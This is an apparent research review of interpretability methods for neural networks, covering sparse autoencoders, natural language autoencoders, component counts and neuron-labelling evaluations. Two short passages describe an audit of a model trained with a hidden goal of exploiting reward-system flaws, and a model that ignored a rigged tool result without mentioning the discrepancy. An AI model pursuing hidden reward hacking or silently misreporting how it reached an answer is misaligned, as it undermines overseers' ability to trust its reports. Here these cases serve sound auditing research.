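Ghosh and colleagues tested how much the features depend on the amount of training data. They compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 or 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million. A feature counted as recovered if its encoder and decoder weights both closely matched those of the same reference feature, with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

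| Type of dictionary, for Gemma-2-2B | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features | 2% | 17% | 29% |

The dictionaries trained on less data reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that another run would find the same features. Looser matches between features can also mislead, as with one moderately similar pair labeled "medical topics" and "mathematical expressions". In a closely matched pair, both features responded to comparatives, often followed by "than".

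These figures may overstate the agreement between independent runs. In two of the three example pairs, the matching features have the same position in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely by chance among tens of thousands of features, and suggests that the runs started from the same random weights.

### Splitting, absorption and sharding

The sparsity penalty can produce features that are hard to interpret. In the example, "comparatives" has a strength of 2 and "animals" a strength of 1. Another dictionary could have a single feature for comparisons between animals, with a length of 1 and pointing along (2, 1, 0). This feature would rebuild exactly the same activation with a strength of √5, or about 2.24, which would lower the penalty from 0.3 to about 0.22. If the two concepts often occur together, training is therefore more likely to produce the combined feature.

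A larger dictionary has room for several narrow features in place of one broad feature, and researchers call this replacement feature splitting. The one-layer model in *Towards Monosemanticity* had hundreds of features for "the" in different contexts. Neither level of detail is obviously right for explaining an input.

Feature absorption is more dangerous for a reader. Suppose the word "cat" should activate an "animals" feature and a "cat" feature, each with a strength of 1 and with directions at right angles. If the "cat" direction tilts to include the animal direction, the "cat" feature alone can rebuild the activation with a strength of 1.41 instead of a total of 2. The "animals" feature then fires on dogs and horses but not on cats, so a reader relying on it would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented an animal. More training data doesn't reliably solve this. Ghosh and colleagues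 found that dictionaries trained on less data often had less absorption than the reference.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a related problem called sharding, in which features fire in different contexts but have nearly the same effect on the model. In a dictionary for Pythia-160M, a small open model, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired on the same token only seven times. When the researchers added each feature's direction to the model in a set of test prompts, both raised the logit of the word "aim" by similar amounts, 0.56 and 0.61. A reader who saw only the features' labels would think the model had done two different things.

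### Are the strongest features the clearest?

A person reading a list of 300 features will probably start with the strongest. Zhang and Wang used more than 600 dictionaries to test whether the strongest features have clearer meanings. They ranked features by dominance, a feature's average share of the total strength on an input. A language model described each feature, and another model tried to rank three texts from that description by how strongly they activated the feature. Guessing would give the right order one time in six.

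The ranking was right 61.8 percent of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1 percent of the time for the rest. The most dominant features were also more likely to have a near-duplicate direction elsewhere in the dictionary. The researchers call this hidden polysemanticity, because an average over all features gives very little weight to the few that dominate most inputs.

However, the gap was only about 5 percentage points for TopK dictionaries, which allow a fixed number of active features, and two other designs had no significant gap. Dominant features were also less pure in a test on artificial data with known concepts, so the language models used as judges are probably not the cause. The result is a good reason to check the strongest features individually, but it doesn't show that they are useless.

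Dominance also measures strength, which was a poor guide to effect in Oskin's model. The same could be true of dictionary features, so it would be safer to rank them by the effect of removing them.

### Putting features and activations into words

Labelling millions of features from example texts is slow, so *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to label a feature from its direction alone. The method adds the direction to the model's internal state while the model processes a fixed prompt, and trains the later layers to write the label. The best version used a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and 48,000 labelled features. On new features, its labels agreed with existing ones 52, 56 or 81 percent of the time, depending on the test set, compared with at most 2.5 percent without the training.

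The existing labels were themselves summaries of example texts, so agreement with them is an imperfect measure of accuracy. One feature's existing label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while SAEVerbalizer's label was "forever". The feature's strongest activations were all on the word "forever", so the new label seems better. Meng and colleagues ran each configuration only once. Their method gives a feature the same label on every input, so a person still needs the dictionary to find out which features are active on a given input.

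A natural language autoencoder describes a single activation in prose, without a dictionary of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. The researchers first train both models on summaries of text, so that the verbaliser starts out writing readable English, and then use reinforcement learning to reward descriptions that lead to a better reconstruction.

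They score the result by the share of variance it explains:

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A score of 0 means the description is no more useful than always guessing the average activation, and a score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction. The finished versions for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions seem to convey most of their information through the ordinary meaning of their words, rather than through a private code between the two models. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, the score fell only slightly.

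Editing a description can also change what the model does. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the line break already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers replaced the references to rabbits with mice, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. The model then stopped using "rabbit", and the new line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is good evidence that the description reflected a real plan, although the editing method was unreliable.

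### Does a good reconstruction mean a true description?

Anthropic's introduction, *natural language autoencoders*, defines a good explanation of an activation as one that allows an accurate reconstruction, since nobody knows what an activation really encodes. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that a sentence can identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. For example, if the verbaliser outputs "the text mentions King Jungjong" whenever a passage is about Korea's Joseon dynasty, the reconstructor can learn to rebuild the right activation from this sentence, even if the passage never mentions him.

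*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which a language model had to pick the true description of an activation from a pair. The model chose correctly in all 320 comparisons where the other description belonged to a different activation. When the alternative was a fluent version of the true description with one, two or four false claims, the model chose correctly only 56 to 64 percent of the time. The descriptions are specific enough to tell activations apart, but false details in them are hard to spot.

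Autoencoders' descriptions of activations often contain false details. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the claims in descriptions from four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. The text the model had read contradicted or did not support between 76 and 93 percent of the claims. For a passage about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave three wrong names.

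A claim about what the model predicts will come next could be right without any support in the text so far, so the three-quarters of claims without support aren't necessarily all false. The descriptions were also useful enough that another language model, given only the description, answered multiple-choice questions about the text correctly 79 to 86 percent of the time and picked the true continuation from ten options at least 96 percent of the time.

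Studies disagree somewhat about whether more training helps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with more training. Lek and colleagues retrained the method on three open models and found that unsupported claims and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved. Neither result suggests that a better reconstruction score makes individual claims more trustworthy. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that users still rely mainly on this score, although the method's inventors warned that training doesn't force descriptions to be faithful.

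The inventors recommend trusting broad themes over details, and trusting a claim more if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. Both rules worked in their tests, but the tests covered only claims about the text, which a person can check by reading it. They don't show whether the rules also work for claims about what the model is planning or suspects, which are more valuable.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a short final stage of training to directly reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones. This made the claims considerably more accurate, but the descriptions became vague when they used the same method throughout training. They also found evidence that the descriptions can reveal information missing from a model's answers. Qwen3-8B, an open model, usually identified an author's age, native language or historical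 period more accurately from descriptions of its activations than from the text itself.

In one audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave automated investigators a model with a hidden goal of exploiting known flaws in its reward system. Investigators with a natural language autoencoder could find the root cause without the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. But the verbaliser, which writes the autoencoder's descriptions, started as a copy of the model under investigation and had the same knowledge in its weights, so some of what it wrote may have come from there instead of from the activation. A sparse autoencoder has much less room to add information that isn't in the activation, because its encoder only applies one set of weights and a threshold.

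Researchers can therefore use each method to check the other. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 used a code execution tool for an arithmetic problem. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the right answer, 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The verbal descriptions suggested that it had already worked out the answer before it called the tool. With this lead, the researchers looked for evidence that a person could test by tracing the effects of individual dictionary features on the output. They found a feature for numbers ending in 91 that was active while the model was still processing the question. It influenced the answer more than the feature for 92 at the tool's result.

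## Can an ordinary model be read on one input without a dictionary?

Oskin argued in September 2026 that an ordinary model appears to spread each prediction over thousands of units mostly because of how researchers count them. That appearance makes dictionaries seem necessary. His evidence comes from his own ordinary GELU model, which has 46,080 components (feed-forward units and attention channels), and from twelve models that other people trained, with up to 7 billion parameters.

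### Two ways to count contributors

Positive and negative logit contributions add up to a net amount. To find how many components account for a prediction, a researcher ranks them and counts how many it takes to reach 90 percent of a total. This number depends heavily on which total the researcher uses.

Suppose two units contribute +8 and +3 to a token's logit, 100 units contribute +0.1 each, and another 100 contribute −0.1 each. The small contributions cancel, so the net is 11. Oskin's rule is to add up the signed contributions, largest first, until the sum reaches 90 percent of the net, which is 9.9 here. The two large units are enough. If we ignore the signs, the total is 8 + 3 + 20 = 31, and 90 percent of that is 27.9. The two large units supply 11, so the other 16.9 must come from 169 small ones, for a total of 171 units.

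| Total used | Units needed in the example | Components needed in Oskin's model |
|---|---|---|
| Net | 2 | 53 |
| Positive contributions only | 81 | 11,974 |
| Absolute values | 171 | 23,971 |

The last column gives medians over 115 predictions that the model made with a probability of at least 30 percent. Less confident predictions involve more components. The median net count also ranged from 45 to 107 across training runs of the same model. Using 99 percent instead of 90 percent mattered much less, increasing the count by at most a quarter.

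But the small units in the example do matter. The 100 positive ones add a total of 10, and without them the logit would be 1 instead of 11. The net count leaves them out because the negative units cancel them, but we could equally say that the negative units cancel the +8, and the sum would be the same. So we need other evidence to treat the small contributions as background.

Oskin looked for such evidence in 100 pairs of positions in each of six models. Both positions in a pair had the same last four tokens, but the model confidently predicted a different token at each. The ratio of negative to positive contributions was about the same for the token that lost as for other candidate tokens. Its net contribution was still positive in at least 95 percent of pairs, and it lost because the winner's was larger. The negative contributions therefore look like a background that affects most tokens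 similarly, and the reason one word beat another is to be found mainly in what promoted the winner.

Some of this background is routine, since a fixed linear map applied to the state entering a layer accounts for 74 percent of the length of what a typical layer adds to the residual stream. In squared length, which reconstruction scores for sparse autoencoders use, the map accounts for only about 55 percent, so it misses nearly half of what the layer adds.

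### Removing 13 components or keeping eight

A count of contributions can't show whether the prediction depends on those components, so Oskin removed them in order, largest contribution first, until the prediction changed. This took a median of 13 components, excluding the 27 percent of cases in which no cut-off on the list changed the prediction. Including those cases raises the median to 32. Removing the same number of random components changed at most 5 percent of predictions.

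The 13 components are necessary only as a group, because the model may still make the same prediction when any single one is removed. The model also partly compensates for removals, so the token's logit fell by only 42 to 50 percent of the contributions that Oskin removed. In a small sample, removing more components restored the original prediction in 28 percent of the cases where an earlier removal had changed it.

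He then ran the opposite test, keeping a few components at the final position and setting all the others there to zero. The components he kept had to work from the current token's embedding and one another's output. His search started with the necessary set. It repeatedly found the member whose contribution had fallen furthest and restored the components that supplied it, until the model predicted the original token. It then removed every component that was not needed for that prediction.

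Oskin started with 150 predictions and excluded the 12 percent for which the token's embedding alone produced the right answer. The search succeeded on 115 of the rest, with a median of eight components. Eight random components never reproduced the prediction, and the eight largest contributors did so only 7 percent of the time.

Eight components are only part of the explanation, because the rest of the model still runs normally at every earlier position and the attention channels in the set can read the results. The search also requires the answer in advance, and it doesn't find a unique set. When Oskin started it from random components, a fifth of the resulting sets shared no components with the originals. When he traced each prediction back through the components that supplied its main contributors, he reached a median of 736 components, or 1.6 percent of the model, and the trace stopped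 at attention channels.

In one example, the model predicted "have" with 33 percent probability after "When everything is going well then you just". A similar search found 18 components that were enough to reproduce this prediction. Only one of them, an attention channel in layer 1, changed the prediction when Oskin removed it from the intact model. This channel feeds a unit in layer 10 that promotes "make", "raise" and "ask", and that unit feeds another in layer 11 that promotes "have", "has" and "had". The two units make sense because a verb should come next. But the attention channel responds to "national" and "cor" and promotes "cy", "sh" and "interpreter", which doesn't explain why the prediction depended on it.

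### The same counts in models that other people trained

Oskin applied the same tests to the twelve outside models without changing them. The table gives medians for his own model and six of the others.

| Model | 90% of the net | 90% of the absolute total | Removal changes the prediction | Enough to reproduce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin's GELU model | 53 | 23,971 | 13 | 8 |
| GPT-2, 124 million | 81 | 21,390 | 12 | 6 |
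| OPT, 125 million | 31 | 3,291 | 6 | 16 |
| Gemma-3, 1 billion | 208 | 66,695 | 22 | 2 |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 162 | 122,212 | 14 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 191 | 210,394 | 9 | 2 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 330 | 194,783 | 34 | 2 |

Across all twelve models, the median sufficient set had between 2 and 16 components, with the largest models at the low end of that range. The gap between the two ways of counting was large in every model, so it isn't specific to Oskin's training method.

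The smallest numbers need some caution. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the search succeeded on only 32 of 60 predictions, and the other 28 may depend on much larger sets of components. In Gemma-3, a single component was enough for 49 of 134 predictions. Oskin examined a sample of these components and found that they mostly produced punctuation and function words, which are less interesting to explain than a decision or a fact.

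Logit contributions miss indirect effects, so they also tend to overstate the importance of late layers. Oskin found that the later half of the layers in his own model had about twice the direct contribution of the earlier half, but removing the later half's top components changed only slightly more predictions than removing the earlier half's.

### Does the contrast of 15 with 1,200 survive?

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* reports about 1,200 effective contributors to the prediction of "than" after "bigger" in an ordinary model, and about 15 in a decorrelated Boolean one. It gives no formula for "effective contributors", and Oskin's September paper doesn't repeat the count for that prediction using the net.

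The larger number could consist mostly of contributions that cancel out. A common formula for an effective number is 1 / Σp², where p is each component's share of the absolute total. In the example with +8 and +3, this gives about 13. With 1,000 small units of each sign instead of 100, it gives about 479, although the net is still 11 and two units are still enough to reach 90 percent of it.

The nearest comparison comes from the set-operation and single-sigmoid models that Oskin trained for the September paper.

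| Median number of components | Ordinary GELU | Set operations | Single sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach 90% of the net | 53 | 36 | 34 |
| Removal changes the prediction | 13 | 5 | 4 |
| Enough to reproduce it | 8 | 21 | 12 |
| Found by tracing back | 736 | 120 | 99 |

By the net count, the ordinary model has about 1.5 times as many contributors as the set-operation model. Even that ratio may be too high, because a double unit counts as one component although it has two write columns. The difference might still be large for "than", since the set-operation model had no decorrelation penalty and these counts are medians over many predictions. But there is little reason to expect an 80-fold difference in general.

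Built-in structure helps most when a person traces a prediction back through the network, where it cuts the number of components about sixfold. The single sigmoid does at least as well, so the benefit doesn't seem to come from the logical operations. In the test that keeps only a few components, the ordinary model needed the fewest of the three.

### Naming the components

A short list of components is useful only if a person can tell what they do. To name components by their output, Oskin recorded the main contributors to 1.5 million predictions. He counted a component as named if it was a main contributor at least 20 times and the tokens it helped predict were more alike than random tokens of similar frequency. About 48 percent of components met both criteria. Most of these were in later layers, and they typically promoted a grammatical group such as first names or units of measurement.

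These names come from behaviour, but a component's write column can also predict what the component does. Oskin amplified components in 360 edits, and in 97 percent of them the tokens promoted by the amplified component's write column moved more than the tokens promoted by other components' write columns.

On a single input, a person also has to check the sign of the activation. In Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, almost half of the components that carried a prediction had negative activations. A negative activation makes a component lower the scores of the tokens its write column would otherwise promote. When Oskin ignored the sign, the success rate of the amplification test in these models fell from 96 or 97 percent to between 52 and 57 percent.

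The weights are most useful for naming what a unit detects. A read row can only be interpreted relative to the states that reach its layer, so Oskin first built a table of the average state for each of 512 common tokens. He put each token into the same position in 16 texts and averaged the state entering the feed-forward block. The dot product of a token's average state and a unit's read row predicts how strongly the token drives the unit. To check the predictions, he measured the unit's activations on the same tokens in 16 other texts.

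For the eight strongest tokens, agreement was 58.9 percent after correcting for chance. Chance agreement is only 8/512, or 1.6 percent, so the correction is small and the weights identified nearly five of the eight tokens. Comparing the read row directly with the output vocabulary, as the logit lens does for write columns, identified only 7 percent. Building the table takes many runs of the model but doesn't require training a second model.

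Longer lists are less reliable, and with 256 tokens the agreement was below chance. This happens because GELU's output dips below zero for moderately negative inputs, then rises back towards zero as the inputs become more negative. An input of −1 gives about −0.16, while an input of −3 gives about −0.004, so the lower input produces the higher activation. About 60 percent of the inputs to GELU in this model were in the range where the order reverses. A sigmoid preserves the order, and the agreement for sigmoid units was 78 percent with eight tokens and 82 percent with 256.

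The method worked even better for attention channels in the ordinary model, where agreement was 84 percent for eight tokens and 90 percent for 128, from a pool of 256. There is no GELU between a channel's weights and its value. The result shows what a channel would collect from a position, but not why the head attends there.

An accurate list of the tokens that drive a unit may still not describe a single concept. Of the 40 tokens that drove a typical unit most strongly, about 11 were clearly related in the model's token embeddings, and these accounted for 28 percent of the response. The other 72 percent came from tokens with no shared meaning detectable in the embeddings. Oskin sorted these tokens by the earlier components that supplied them, which separated out groups such as modal verbs and third-person pronouns.

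The sorting depends on maps between layers that he had to fit to data, although he set out to avoid fitting anything. It is also weak evidence about any one connection, so someone looking at one trace shouldn't rely much on a single connection's label. Given one token that drove a unit and one that didn't, the signal in the ordinary model ranked the first higher only 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When he tested individual connections between components, only 13 percent clearly beat random controls.

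### Why a badly trained model can look readable

The worst of Oskin's eight GELU training runs had a perplexity of 39.5, about twice the normal value. It was also his most readable model by the net count, because a single component carried 90 percent of a typical prediction. This readability score was a sign that the model had collapsed and kept little variety, as were the failed runs' high scores for identifying inputs from weights.

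Another collapsed model scored 16.9 times the random level on a test of how strongly each unit favoured its best name, but its 1,536 units shared only nine names. Collapse doesn't always show up this way, since three failed runs of the sigmoid model had ordinary net counts. Oskin therefore excluded failed runs on quality alone, before calculating any readability score.

Even in a healthy model, a unit's name depends on how a researcher summarises its activations. The researcher can average a token's activation over many texts, or rank the tokens within each text and average the ranks. Switching from the first method to the second lowered the agreement for Oskin's ordinary model by about 18 percentage points.

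### Turning a neuron reading into a measurement

In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) treats a claim about what a neuron responds to as a claim about some population of inputs. Researchers often use a few similar prompts or a sample of real text, so they can't say exactly what that population is. Wilam instead generates prompts from a written list of factors, such as variable names, nesting and nearby code, with each factor as frequent as it is in a large collection of Python files.

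To study the Python "for" loop, the method uses three sets of prompts:

- Set A contains real "for" loops.
- Set B contains the word "for" in other roles, such as in a comment or a string, with similar code around it.
- Set C contains ordinary code, which shows how each neuron normally behaves.

A neuron's score is its average activation on "for" in set A minus its average in set B, divided by its normal spread in set C at similar positions. For example, if the averages are 3 and 1 and the spread is 0.5, the score is (3 − 1) / 0.5 = 4. Subtracting set B removes the response to the word itself, and dividing by the spread makes neurons with different scales comparable. The scores of all the neurons form the profile of the "for" loop.

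Wilam then draws sets A and B again, keeping the basic examples but changing their surroundings. The distance between the two profiles is the unit of noise for later comparisons. Nine checks follow, and the method must pass two of them before anyone uses the profile. One shuffles the labels of sets A and B, and the other splits a single set in half. The real profile must be larger than almost all the false profiles these produce.

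Wilam tested the method on OpenCoder-1.5B, an open code-writing model with 147,456 feed-forward neurons, using it to read 169 Python constructs. The two draws gave very similar profiles, with a median cosine similarity of 0.986. Both required checks passed for all 31 constructs on which they could run.

The model's predictions also depended on the high-scoring neurons. For each construct, Wilam called the highest-scoring 5 percent of neurons its carriers. The test covered 16 constructs with positions where the grammar fixes the next token. Removing the carriers raised the loss at those positions by a median of 0.40 nats more than removing random neurons did. For 14 of the 16 constructs, removing the carriers raised the loss more than the average random removal did.

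The profiles also separate different uses of the same word. In Python, "for" can start a loop or appear inside a comprehension, which builds a list in one expression. The carriers for these two uses overlapped by about 25 percent, compared with 87 percent for two draws for the same use and 5 percent expected by chance. A trained classifier was less informative because it separated set A from set B almost perfectly for nearly every construct, so it couldn't show which constructs were more alike.

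The checks also showed that changing the mixture of factors moved a typical profile by 2.34 times the noise unit, so a profile describes only the population that the researcher declared. For eight constructs, including the "for" loop, the code around the target differed too much between sets A and B, so their profiles partly reflect that difference. Wilam has so far applied the method to only one model.

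A profile is an average over hundreds of prompts, so it doesn't show what an activation means on any one of them. A person could still use a neuron's normal level and spread at similar positions to judge whether its activation on a given prompt is unusual. But each construct has 7,373 carriers, and those for the "for" loop were concentrated among neurons that also carry many other constructs, so high activation in one of these carriers is weak evidence that the model has detected a loop.

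## Which units do people and automated tests find easier to understand?

Finding out which kind of unit is easier to understand in general requires comparing units that nobody chose for their readability. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024; revised March 2026) reports such a comparison, with 481 participants and two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16.

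### Matching pictures to units

Colin and colleagues took 80 neurons from layers throughout each network and paired each with a direction in the same layer. They found the directions with non-negative matrix factorisation, an older method related to the sparse autoencoder. This factorisation rewrites activations as sums of a few patterns with no negative numbers. For each neuron, they collected the 300 images that activated it most, learned ten patterns from the whole layer's activations on those images, and kept the pattern that was most often the strongest.

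On each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that did not, then decided which of two new images belonged with the activating ones. Each participant did 40 trials, either all with neurons or all with dictionary patterns. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy on average.

| Network and design | People who completed it | Correct, neurons | Correct, dictionary patterns |
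|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original task | 133 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, similar objects in both sets | 130 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, similar objects in both sets | 129 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The "similar objects" design was meant to prevent a shortcut in the original task. If the nine non-activating images all show monkeys and so does one of the new images, a participant can pick the other one without knowing what the unit detects. The researchers therefore chose non-activating images that showed the same kinds of object as the activating ones. The advantage of dictionary patterns in ResNet50 then grew from about 5 to 9 percentage points, although the researchers looked through the trials and judged that the control had only partly worked.

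We can estimate how often people recognised the pattern by assuming that they guessed on the other trials. If they recognised it on a share s of trials, their accuracy would be s + (1 − s)/2. For ResNet50 with the control, this gives a recognition rate of about 52 percent for neurons and 70 percent for dictionary patterns.

The advantage of dictionary patterns over neurons was greater in deeper layers. Accuracy for dictionary patterns rose with depth in both networks, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.38. The correlations for neurons were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

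Dictionary patterns would be less useful if they were easier to recognise but mattered less to the classification. Colin and colleagues tested whether they mattered less by estimating how sensitive the network's output was to small changes in each unit. They found no significant difference between dictionary patterns and neurons in ResNet50, and the patterns mattered slightly more in VGG16.

This is good evidence that the strongest images for a dictionary pattern have more in common than the strongest images for a neuron, but weaker evidence about explaining a neuron's activation on one image. If a neuron responds to dogs and violins, the dictionary pattern paired with it may cover only the dogs, and a person would need another pattern to explain its response to a violin. The task also left out weak activations, since it took all the activating examples from a unit's top 150 images.

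The choice of units also affected how the networks compared. People found ResNet50 easier to understand than VGG16 when they saw dictionary patterns, but not when they saw neurons. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) therefore uses sparse autoencoder features to compare newer vision models. According to the same paper, forced-choice tasks are flawed because people can solve some trials by elimination, so the true chance level differs from model to model. If so, the estimates of 52 and 70 percent are probably too high.

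### How a label can score well and still be wrong

For language models, most comparisons use automated scores. One language model labels a unit, and a second uses the label to predict the unit's activity on new texts. In a simulation test, the second model predicts how active the unit will be, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the real activations. In a detection test, it predicts only whether each text activates the unit. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a median detection score of about 0.74 for dictionary features, compared with 0.51 for random labels.

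We can treat a label as a prediction of when a unit fires. Its recall is the share of firing inputs that fit the label, and its precision is the share of inputs fitting the label on which the unit fires. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the example of a neuron that fires on pets. Suppose we test it on 1,000 pictures, of which 30 show dogs, 20 show cats, 150 show other animals and 800 show no animal. The neuron fires only on the dogs and cats.

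| Label | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | Overlap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| "pet" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "animal" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.46 |

Overlap is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either or both. Overlap and correlation are clearly highest for "pet". But "animal" is too broad and still has perfect recall, and "dog" is too narrow and still has perfect precision and 98 percent accuracy.

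Recall is a particular problem because researchers measure it when they show people a unit's strongest inputs and ask whether the label fits. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is perhaps the most common way to evaluate labels.

Guide Labs tested Steerling's known concepts by measuring the chance that an input with the concept activates the unit more than an input without it. This measure has the opposite problem. In this example it is 0.99 for "dog", counting ties as half, because most pictures without a dog don't contain a cat either.

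Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores with two sanity checks. To imitate a label that is too narrow, they randomly removed half of the places where the correct concept was marked as present. To imitate one that is too broad, they marked it as present in as many extra places, chosen at random. A good score should fall in both cases, and they required it to do so for more than 90 percent of neurons.

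Five scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, overlap, F1 (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Adding labels never lowered recall. Removing labels lowered precision for only 46 percent of neurons and accuracy for only 24 percent. The failures mostly involved rare concepts, which is a serious drawback for testing dictionary features, since training encourages those to fire rarely.

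Even a good score can mislead when the sample is badly chosen. Many studies save effort by testing a label on a unit's strongest inputs and an equal number of random ones. With 25 of each in the pet example, fewer than four of the random pictures would typically show another animal, and the correlation for "animal" would rise from 0.46 to about 0.86. In the real tests, adding labels lowered the correlation for nearly all neurons when the researchers used all the inputs, but for only 60 percent when they used this kind of sample.

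Detection tests with equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts have a similar weakness. Suppose a label is right for 90 percent of each kind, but the unit activates on only 1 percent of ordinary texts. Out of 10,000 ordinary texts, the label would fit 90 of the 100 that activate the unit and 990 that don't. The detection score would be 0.9, but only about 8 percent of the texts that fit the label would activate the unit.

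### Neurons and dictionary features in language models

Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random dictionary features with 100 random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the features scored significantly higher on a simulation test. The score was a rank correlation on a mixture of top and random inputs, a measure that failed both of Oikarinen and colleagues' checks. But Templeton and colleagues also inspected 50 features and 50 neurons by hand, and found that the neurons typically responded to several unrelated things.

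Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, found a much smaller difference. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, they compared neurons with two kinds of dictionary, a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder, which is trained to predict a feed-forward block's output from its input. They also tried keeping only the ten most active neurons at each token and setting the rest to zero. One of the researchers then rated 50 units of each kind without knowing where they came from.

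| Units | Automated score | Readable, out of 50 | Readable and about more than a surface pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 0.710 | 14 | 8 |
| Ten strongest neurons | 0.772 | 18 | 9 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.782 | 15 | 9 |
| Transcoder | 0.790 | 27 | 11 |
| Neurons in a random, untrained model | 0.679 | – | – |

An automated judge finds patterns even in the untrained model, so the other scores are weak evidence of how understandable the units are. People rated neurons and the sparse autoencoder's features almost the same. The transcoder did better, but mainly because it had more features for surface patterns such as a particular word or punctuation mark.

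Keeping the ten strongest neurons closed most of the gap in the automated score without a second model. Those neurons may be easy to label, but they explained only 16 percent of the variance in the block's output, compared with 70 percent for the sparse autoencoder.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) helps explain why the results depend so much on how researchers select activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski scored units by how well a language model could use the texts that activate them to tell them apart. In Gemma 3 4B, neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the texts came from each unit's strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the texts covered the full range. This is a problem for reading a single input, because a neuron will usually be well below its maximum and a label based on its strongest examples may not apply.

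Many transcoder features were also close copies of single neurons. In the later layers of the Gemma 3 models, these copies accounted for more than half of all feature activations. A typical copy fired only about a third as often as its neuron, so the dictionary had learned, among other things, to filter out the neuron's weaker activations.

The dictionaries did have a clear advantage for narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for detectors of 1,500 two-word phrases. They picked the best unit for each phrase and checked whether the text that activated it most contained the phrase. It did for 75.6 percent of phrases with transcoder features and almost none with neurons. Yet the selected neurons averaged 0.988 out of 1 at distinguishing text with the phrase from text without it. So a neuron can score very well on a detection test for a concept without standing for that concept.

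### Experts that divide the work

Neurons did better on the phrase test in Gemma 4 26B A4B, where 20.1 percent of phrases had a matching neuron. This is a mixture-of-experts model, a design many large language models now use to save computation. It replaces one large feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a small network called a router scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores, and the model adds up their weighted outputs. A neuron inside an expert therefore processes only the tokens sent to that expert.

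In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested whether this makes neurons easier to read, using 12 models and 58 concepts such as parts of speech and pieces of computer code. For each concept, they ranked neurons by how much their average activation differed between tokens with the concept and tokens without it. They then trained simple classifiers on the top 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 neurons. If a classifier using one neuron does as well as one using 64, the model doesn't need to spread the concept over many neurons.

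In mixture-of-experts models, one neuron often came close to the best possible F1 score, while dense models, which use the whole block for every token, usually needed several. Having more parameters doesn't seem to explain the difference. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token, did better than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses all 7 billion. Models that used a smaller share of their experts at a time also did better. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6 percent, did better than Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 25 percent.

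The method favours mixture-of-experts models in two ways, though. First, Herbst and colleagues reported the best result for each concept, and they searched every expert in every layer of these models but only one block per layer of a dense model. Second, they balanced the examples before routing but tested each expert only on the tokens the router sent to it, so those tokens could be unbalanced. If 95 percent of them have the concept, a classifier that always predicts the concept has an F1 score of 0.97. The router may therefore account for some of the neuron's apparent success.

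Herbst and colleagues also labelled whole experts by giving a language model the 20 texts on which each expert's output was largest, along with the words the expert promoted. Many of the labels describe narrow tasks. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, another completes chemical terms such as "glutamine", and one in Qwen3 responds to the provinces and counties of Iran.

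Another model used these labels to identify which texts activated an expert, given ten that did and ten that didn't. Most experts had F1 scores above 0.8. Answering "yes" every time would score 0.67, so the labels are useful, but a score of 0.8 is less impressive than it might seem.

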